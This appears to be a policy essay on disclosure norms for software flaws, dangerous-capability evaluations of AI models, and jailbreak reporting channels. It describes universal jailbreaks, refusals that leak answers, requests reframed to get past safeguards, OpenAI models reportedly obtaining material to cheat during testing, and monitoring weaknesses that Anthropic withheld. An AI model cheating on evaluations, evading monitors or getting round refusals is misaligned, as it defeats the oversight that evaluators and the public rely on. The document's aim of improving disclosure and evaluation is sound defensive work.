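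Attackers can also work out an exploit from a patch much faster than they used to. After the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security patches, Anand used a language model to turn the changes into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder reports that experienced specialists used to need days. Users therefore have very little time to install a patch. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to patch internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

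In late April, a team called Xint Code published a serious Linux flaw that an AI scan had found in an hour, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim was about to disclose another flaw and had arranged a five-day embargo so that Linux distributors could prepare their patches together. Even five days was too long, because within hours other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

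### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed signs of a flaw in how PHP manages memory. The security team drafted several repairs, but each would have caused new problems. The team made decisions by consensus and nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of staff.

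On 11 August 2026, after two years of apparent safety, the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The Foundation calls OpenAI's discovery independent, although Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme. The security company Wiz reported another way to use the flaw 13 days later.

The developers finished the repair, which changed 390 files, on 18 October and planned to release it on 22 October, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The embargo held until 20 October, when an anonymous post about the flaws appeared online and screenshots of it spread. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working and deleted it, but copies had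 already spread.

The team brought the release forward by one day. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that it did not publish the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. In the meantime, people acted on rumours. Daubois found that the most widely repeated advice protected against a second, related flaw but not the main one.

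At least one company, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, shipped its fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. The dispute matters because an embargo protects much less once attackers know about the flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, which was also before the public leak. If that is right, at least one attacker already knew enough about the flaw to try to use it.

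*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers became much more active once the patches were out, and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that a wave of mass hacking was largely averted, and by December *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome does not show how much the embargo helped, since the emergency patching may have prevented the attacks, or the flaws may have been harder to use than people feared. In November the developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

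### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws on its own and had already found thousands. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release openly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other large organisations, and then to about 40 more that maintain critical software. It also offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security.

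Glasswing delayed access to a tool that finds flaws so that defenders could search first, whereas a normal embargo delays news of one flaw. Ireland's national cyber security centre endorsed the approach, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. But other developers could end the defenders' head start, and Rapid7 notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their own flaw-finding systems that same month.

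The programme also created a gap between defenders with access and those without, which Schneier thought mattered more than what the model could do. Madhavi Singh argued in *ProMarket* that sharing information among members while excluding everyone else might break American antitrust law. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026).

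The main obstacle turned out to be fixing the flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down, according to a June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Early access gives defenders time, but it does little for projects with nobody available to write the fixes.

### Comparing the remedies

Shortening the wait is the simplest remedy, but it leaves a large risk that someone else will find the flaw before it is disclosed. If a flaw is rediscovered once a month on average, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 lowers that risk from 95 per cent to 63 per cent. A shorter deadline helps mainly if it makes vendors fix flaws sooner. If they cannot, disclosure gives attackers the details before users have a patch.

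If all the affected suppliers release their fixes together, none exposes another's customers. But the PHP and Linux cases show how hard it is to keep a flaw secret until the agreed day. In June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites under the Linux Foundation. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and one standard disclosure process. This could speed up joint releases, but it also puts many unpatched flaws in one place.

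Anthropic has published its terms for reporting flaws that its Claude models find. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, compares these terms with the previous version.

| Situation | Old terms | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | Public after 90 days | Public after 30 days |
| Any other flaw | Public after 90 days | Public after 45 days |
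| Flaw that attackers already use | Public after 7 days | Public after 7 days |
| Maintainer does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days |
| Patch is available | Full details after 45 days | Full details after 30 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress 14 days beyond these deadlines, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic also agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, so a slow maintainer has a reason to call a flaw moderate and gain 15 days. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service.

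Anthropic also publishes a ledger of its findings as hashes, which are short codes that a computer derives from a text. In practice, nobody can recover the text from its hash, but when Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match. Szilard's telegram of 1939 similarly offered physicists a way to prove who had found what before letting others read the findings.

After a patch is released, Anthropic waits 30 days before giving full details so that users can install the fix. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day pause, which Silvanovich thinks creates "a false sense of secrecy". Her argument is strongest for open-source software, where anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and most of Anthropic's reports concern such software. But a full explanation may still help less skilled attackers, so a pause can have some value even after experts have worked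 out the flaw.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directed the US Treasury to set up a clearing house with the NSA and CISA within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws, the checking of reports and the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. If five companies found the same flaw, a central body could send the maintainer one report instead of five. But the June *Policy Pulse* objects that the order provides no way to get AI-found flaws to the people who must fix them. The NSA's role may also worry vendors, since the agency sometimes has reasons to keep a flaw secret.

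### Is the 90-day norm finished?

Anand thinks it is. In his view, the norm rests on four assumptions: the finder is probably alone, any other finder will take a while, the vendor has a head start, and attackers need days or weeks to learn from a patch. The cases of 2026 contradict all four. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, went further in April, writing on a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume others could easily find anything a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such reports.

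Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how hard the flaw was to find. A small model on a home computer might have found it, or a company might have spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search. He also argued that dropping embargoes would not produce fixes sooner, because maintainers would have to interrupt their work for every new report. The lists he was writing to already cap embargoes at 14 days, so 90 days was never a universal norm.

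The 90-day deadline still influences both vendors and researchers. Project Zero is abandoning it only gradually, because Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in delay. A firm deadline also works partly because vendors believe it will be enforced, and Project Zero has granted only five exceptions in twelve years. Anthropic has been less strict. In November it was still withholding details of serious flaws that had passed its own 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

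PHP's developers needed 71 days from Calif's report to release a fix, even though the fix was their top priority. A 90-day deadline would have been long enough. Under Anthropic's new terms, a 30-day deadline would have ended on 10 September, and a 14-day extension would have ended on 24 September, one day before the developers opened their proposed fix for review.

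## What do AI evaluators publish, and what do they withhold?

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had set a model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The team withheld the molecules from publication.

A toxic molecule can't be patched like a software flaw, so Urbina's team had no obvious date for releasing the list. People who test AI models for chemical and biological dangers often have the same problem. Since 2025 they have had two sets of advice on what to put in a public report, one written by an industry association mainly to limit hazards and the other by researchers outside the companies so that readers could check the results.

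### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum drew up its tiers in discussions with experts, and the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking. Public information can appear in a paper. Some information is shared only with trusted experts, who may work for governments, research groups, other AI developers or important suppliers. Private information goes only to those who have to act on it, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

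| Item | Who normally sees it | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and scientific field | Public | Evaluators may hide the exact sub-field |
| Outline of the methods, with one example question | Public | Hazardous details come out of the example |
| Methods and results of public benchmarks | Public | Nothing |
| Participants' expertise and experience with AI | Public | Evaluators may give less detail |
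| Models tested | Public | Evaluators may leave out the name of a model with a serious weakness, unless the model is already public |
| Task examples | Public | Hazardous examples go to trusted experts or stay private |
| How the evaluators analysed the data | Public | Details that point to ways of misusing the model go to trusted experts |
| Main findings, such as accuracy and overall risk level | Public | A finding that confirms a new threat may stay unpublished |
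| Limitations of the study | Public | Nothing |
| Full threat models | Trusted experts | The gravest threats stay mostly private |
| Detailed methods | Trusted experts | Public benchmarks can be open; studies of how much AI helps people may stay private |
| Detailed interpretation of the results | Trusted experts | Some of it may become public if the hazard is low |
| Elicitation methods | Trusted experts | The result, though the Forum gives no example |
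| Specific weaknesses of a model | Private | More people may learn of them after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months |
| Training data used to raise a model's biology scores | Private | A developer may still announce that it left certain data out |
| Private test questions and other datasets | Private | Evaluators may share them with trusted experts to help safety testing |

The Forum warns that the right tier for eight of its eighteen items may depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. This protects the details, but readers can learn something when a company that normally names its models and gives examples stops doing so. The public record will also contain more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones.

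Some of the Forum's experts would demand more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Their argument is good, because the company may be using the model's failure on a test to justify releasing it. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to check the test in these cases, which are also the ones where publishing it helps attackers least.

The Forum kept elicitation methods out of the public tier because the experts disagreed about them. It suggests that evaluators might publish how many hours they spent improving the model's performance, or broad principles such as giving the model tools, and share the rest only with trusted experts or withhold it entirely.

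### What a checkable report must contain

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is designed around what readers need. Its developers include staff from the nonprofits METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

The standard has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise. The criteria cover six subjects: the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the company concluded.

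Many of the criteria address ways a correct score can mislead. For example, a company must state in advance which score would suggest a dangerous ability and which would rule one out, or admit that it did not. Otherwise it could set the threshold just above the result after seeing it. It must also say which safeguards were active. A model that refuses half the questions will score badly, but it may answer them correctly for someone who gets past its refusals. Where experts grade written answers, the company should disclose who the graders were, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed.

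The company should also say what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Disclosing these facts would not help anyone build a weapon, so concern about information hazards is a poor reason to omit them.

Small technical details can greatly affect an evaluation's results. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes an example. Reflection's software asked each model to put its chosen letters after the word "answer", and the instructions marked the place for them with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, so the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring. A reader who saw only the scores could not have known about the problem.

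STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A company can earn full marks for candidly describing a bad test, and a high mark does not mean that the model is safe.

### Where the two pull apart

| Subject | What STREAM wants in the public report | What the Forum advises |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI ability that would help | Only trusted experts see the full version |
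| Elicitation | A list of methods at least; for full marks, details of prompts, tools, computing limits and any data used for extra training | Effort and broad principles may be public; the training data stay private |
| Interpretation | Which scores would indicate or rule out danger, and how the evidence supports the conclusion | Overall risk level is public; detailed interpretation goes to trusted experts |
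| Model tested | The exact version | The name may stay out if the result would help an attacker |
| Example question | At least one, with an answer, redacted if necessary | One, redacted if necessary |
| Withheld details | An independent party reads them and adds a statement to the report | Trusted experts may see them |

The gap may be narrower in practice. Under STREAM, a company loses no marks for leaving out sensitive details if it includes such a statement from an independent party. A short public description of a threat model can also satisfy STREAM, even if only experts see the full version.

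The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat details that might be dangerous. The Forum wants evaluators to share such details more widely only when they are highly confident it is safe, while McCaslin and colleagues want them published unless the company has a reason to withhold them. The Forum's trusted experts also have no duty to tell the public what they thought of the material, so readers may not know whether any of them found a problem.

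This matters most for elicitation. A team that reports spending 240 hours on prompts has shown effort, but the prompts may still have been poor. McCaslin and colleagues cite an argument by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that readers learn much less from the words "custom fine-tuning" than they would from the type of data and the method. Naming common techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and web search gives attackers little help, because they can already read about them. The Forum's caution makes more sense for a prompt or training set built specifically to improve a model's answers about weapons. Evaluators could publish the common techniques in full and have an independent party check the specialised ones.

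### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organization built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety to find out whether models can help with practical laboratory problems. The team recruited virologists, many of them at a conference, and 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped questions that failed review or that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322. Most include an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment.

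SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from the areas they knew best, and they averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the test came out in 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the experts on the questions they had answered.

The scoring rule explains much of why experts scored only 21.1 per cent on the version that Reflection used. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has seven statements and errors are independent. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time would get about 21 per cent of such questions right (0.8⁷), and someone who is right about 91 per cent of the time would get about 52 per cent. Reflection's Beam model scored 52 per cent, so a modest advantage on individual statements could produce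 the whole gap. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why readers need the scoring rule as well as the score.

A faulty answer key could also lower the experts' score. The key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio noticed some questions on which AI models consistently gave a different answer. A virologist who had the questions could work out which answers were right.

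SecureBio does not publish the full question set. It runs the test on models itself and gives dated releases to developers, who can run it on their own. Outsiders can read the scoring rule, the description of how the experts wrote the questions, and the scores. A public dashboard shows SecureBio's results for models from nine companies over more than three years, all from the same testing procedure, so readers can compare them with the companies' own figures. Agreement would suggest that nobody had made a gross error in running the test, but it would not show that the answer key was right or that the questions mattered to someone making a weapon.

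Anyone can download Beam, so others who have the questions could repeat Reflection's test. With a closed model, they would also need the company to keep the same version available.

Readers also have to check which questions a score is based on. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on the original test, which includes images. Beam also scored 52 per cent, but on the 107 text-only questions from a revised test of 279. The two scores therefore do not show that the models are equally good at virology.

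### What SecureBio left out in April 2026

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. It ran its question-and-answer tests and several longer tasks, and three biologists spent about 22 hours talking to the model. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions and outscored every expert who had taken the virology test.

The published assessment has a good example of redaction. One task asked the model to recommend a program for redesigning a protein. The model refused to help with that purpose, then named a program for harmless work that was a correct answer to the original question. SecureBio quoted the reply but replaced the purpose and the program with descriptions in square brackets. Readers can see how the refusal gave away the answer, which is the useful finding, but they have to trust SecureBio's judgment that the purpose was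 worrying.

SecureBio was fairly open about other subjects. It named the groups of viruses in its test on human pathogens, though an evaluator following the Forum's advice might have withheld those names. It also described the protein-design tasks step by step without identifying the protein.

SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, a more important omission than the redactions. It therefore could not say whether a determined user would get past the model's refusals, though its biologists found they could sometimes weaken a refusal by giving the request a harmless-sounding purpose. Because the filters were off, the results also do not show what a member of the public would have received from the finished product.

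Refusals make it hard to compare models even when the tester reports them. On the human pathogen test, an older Anthropic model, Opus 4, refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Opus 4 may have known more or may have answered the easier questions. SecureBio publishes the refusal rates and the corrected scores, so readers can at least see the problem.

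### Keeping questions out of training data

To prevent contamination, test makers can put a long random code, called a marker string, in every file of a test. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests from 2022, uses one. Before training a model, developers can discard any document that contains the code. If a model can reproduce the code, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

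Marking test questions with a code keeps them out of training data only if developers filter for the code. It also fails when someone copies a question into a forum post or translates it without including the code, so a model that cannot reproduce the code may still have learned the answers.

Test makers can instead keep the questions private, but to test a closed model, an outsider normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers and rely on the company not to store them or train on them. Some companies also have the questions before testing begins. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept some back as a check.

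Developers cannot easily solve this by searching their own data, because they need a private question, or something derived from it, to look for copies. Giving developers the test so that they can clean their data also makes it easier for a dishonest developer to cheat.

Evaluators can detect contamination by testing models on new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems that closely resembled those in a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new set, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old one. New arithmetic problems are easy to write, but replacing the questions in a virology test means finding dozens of specialists again.

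Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this makes the model look more dangerous, which its developer has no reason to want. But a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to refuse them or get them wrong. The model would then look safer than it is, because it might still answer similar questions from an attacker.

Models can now search for test answers themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested obtained material that helped them cheat. Evaluators therefore have to secure the answers during a test as well as keep them out of the training data.

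Contamination alone does not justify keeping test questions secret permanently. A test maker can publish a few questions and leave them out of the score, or release the whole test once it has become too easy for current models. Neither is safe when the questions are hazardous, so evaluators should say whether they are withholding a question because of contamination or because of hazard.

### When the withheld evidence changes the verdict

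In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers, among other things, the danger that the company's models might act against its wishes. Anthropic argues, in part, that safeguards would probably stop such a model from causing a catastrophe. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models.

METR was able to read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

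Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a sound reason to omit the examples, since a description of what the monitoring misses could help a person or a model evade it. But the omission also happened to favour the company, and the public learned of this only because an outsider compared the two versions. METR could report the direction of the error without revealing the examples, much as McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

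Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's report, so they could not look for problems that it did not mention. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. After the company commented, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved a method, but changed none of their conclusions. The company's power to block publication is still worrying, because the public might never hear of a blocked review.

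METR had better terms for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The company could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

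### Who decides, and who can appeal?

Under the Forum's tiers, a company can decide for itself what to withhold. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a more formal procedure for AI safety research, with four levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** researchers release the code, the testing procedure, the combined results and, where the law allows, the data.
- **Public with redactions:** they remove dangerous prompts, model files or details of attacks, and record the reason.
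- **Controlled access:** they give sensitive material to vetted people who will try to repeat the result or break it.
- **Delayed release:** they announce the restriction now and release the material later.

These levels separate the evidence for a claim from the means of causing harm. Navaie compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. The comparison works well for grading methods and statistics but less well for test questions, because a question and its answer in a biology test can be both evidence for the claim and a means of causing harm.

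A small committee would choose the level and sign a statement of its reasons. If any part of the statement is missing, the restriction should not go ahead. A public log would show what kind of material the researchers have withheld and when the next review is due. For claims that a company uses to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical research.

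Other people could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the restriction had continued past its review date. A new committee would decide the appeal. The scientists who wanted the botulinum toxin's sequence in 2013 had no way to appeal.

The appeal is weaker than it sounds, because up to half of the new committee may have taken part in the original decision. Navaie also sets no deadline for the committees, which could be a problem for companies that release models every few weeks. To try out the wider set of rules, Navaie scored eight existing papers and reported agreement of 0.79 between scorers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People can apparently apply the scoring consistently, but the exercise did not test the committee or the appeals.

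### How much an outside evaluator can see

An independent evaluator's statement is worth little if the evaluator had almost no access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, from January 2026, suggests three levels of access.

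| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send questions and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A model with much stronger abilities than the last |
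| AL3 | They can examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive | A model of a new order of ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Better access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Evaluators who can train a model further may find a dangerous ability that ordinary questions would not reveal. With more time and information, they can also repeat a test and discover that an alarming score was wrong. But evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, while others get no access before release.

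Companies have reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. An evaluator who is allowed to retrain the model learns how to remove its safeguards, and one who works for several companies may accidentally carry secrets between them. The January proposal recommends temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator opened, and on-site rooms for reading documents. An AI company can often keep the model on its own computers and let evaluators work with it there, whereas IBBIS, which vets applicants for Microsoft's toxin data, has to let the material leave its control.

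Deeper access also gives evaluators more information that they cannot publish. METR's November review drew on far more evidence than its October review, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the November review, and readers cannot inspect most of the evidence behind it. Readers have to rely more on METR's judgement, so it is more important that METR can say what it saw and describe anything Anthropic removed.

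## How are jailbreaks reported and disclosed?

An outside tester under contract can report a jailbreak to the people who hired them. A researcher without a contract has to find another way to reach the company, and in August 2026 several of the largest AI companies had no channel designed for such reports.

In some respects a jailbreak is like a software flaw. The finder can report it privately, and the developer can usually do something about it, often by training a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, then unlike a software patch, this fix applies to every user at once, and attackers cannot download it to see what changed.

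But the repair is often incomplete. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The most serious jailbreaks are universal, meaning they work across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so fixing one would have left the rest.

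Universal jailbreaks can also be quick to find. According to *Policy Pulse*, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find one that defeated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every harmful cyber request the institute tried. Other skilled teams could probably do the same, so attackers may already know a method even if the company keeps the report secret.

One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked in almost the same form on chatbots from seven or eight companies. The center told five of the companies on 6 March 2025, 50 days before it published its note on 25 April. It told Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which left X 17 days to prepare. Four days after publication, only DeepSeek had a statement on record, which called the finding a traditional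 jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. The center reported that affected vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but did not name those vendors.

Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. A jailbreak that no longer works on any hosted model may work on those copies for years. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so a jailbreak adds less to what an attacker can already do.

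### Where can a researcher report one?

Many AI researchers do not know which channels exist for reporting flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. People who had found flaws in several companies' models repeatedly asked the team where to report the flaws, and the answer was often to fill out several forms.

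Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers with specific programmes for jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| Channel | What it accepts | Who may use it | Confidentiality | Who grades severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological programme | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Accepted applicants | NDA that covers even fixed jailbreaks, with no end date | Anthropic, using an internal rubric |
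| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | No terms stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model | Anyone | No NDA; the finder coordinates the timing of publication with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's bounty | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | NDA that covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | OpenAI, using an unpublished rubric |

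Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's AI bug bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, but it sends reports of harmful content elsewhere, as Longpre and colleagues found. Users can click a thumbs-down button or file a legal complaint. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular answer, and no promise that anyone would act.

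SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks that required no application. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, which covers its code and infrastructure, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for them. Under the bounty's policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers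 who follow the rules. Because the bounty excludes jailbreaks, someone who reports one cannot be sure that these promises apply.

AI researchers have worried about legal risk for some time, because looking for harmful answers usually violates a developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which preceded the FLARE-AI project, lists the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators among the main obstacles to reporting.

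### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Researchers apply to the biological programme through HackerOne, the bug bounty platform. Those accepted get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in a single invitation-only programme that also covered cyberattacks.

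Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or to reveal the questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. When its own models find serious flaws in other people's software, Anthropic plans to publish after 30 days.

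The cyber programme, launched in the summer of 2026, is far more open. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Fable 5. A better reason to treat biology differently is that there is no quick patch for a new pathogen. That justifies keeping the model's answers and the test questions secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how many universal jailbreaks people have found or how long the company took to fix them.

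### The August 2026 proposals

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. They argue that current NDAs push researchers to either stay silent permanently or post their findings on social media. Even though FAR.AI has contacts inside the companies, Gleave has found that developers listen but dispute the severity of a finding, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

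They also suspect that fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to acknowledge reports. A written record that a developer knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but they give no case in which it led a company to ignore a report. They acknowledge that SpaceXAI's silence could equally have come from an understaffed safety team.

They want developers to make four changes immediately:

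- **Narrower NDAs:** researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies.
- **A public severity rubric:** it would be detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a finding qualifies. An independent expert would ideally hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count such cases in its published statistics.
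- **Year-round channels:** these would cover several kinds of harm, replacing contests that last a month or two and target one product.
- **Regular sharing between companies:** developers would exchange jailbreak data and defences. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much they use it.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house. It would check the identity of anyone who submits a jailbreak and grade each finding with help from outside specialists. It would then alert all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the companies, and release figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each company took to fix them.

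The clearing house would spare researchers from reporting the same jailbreak to every company. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic currently asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to contact each organisation separately. But the clearing house would hold many unfixed jailbreaks, which would make it attractive to thieves. The companies would also be paying for an organisation that grades their failures, so its funding would have to continue even when they disliked a grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave leave open how long the embargo should last.

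### The companies' case for the present system

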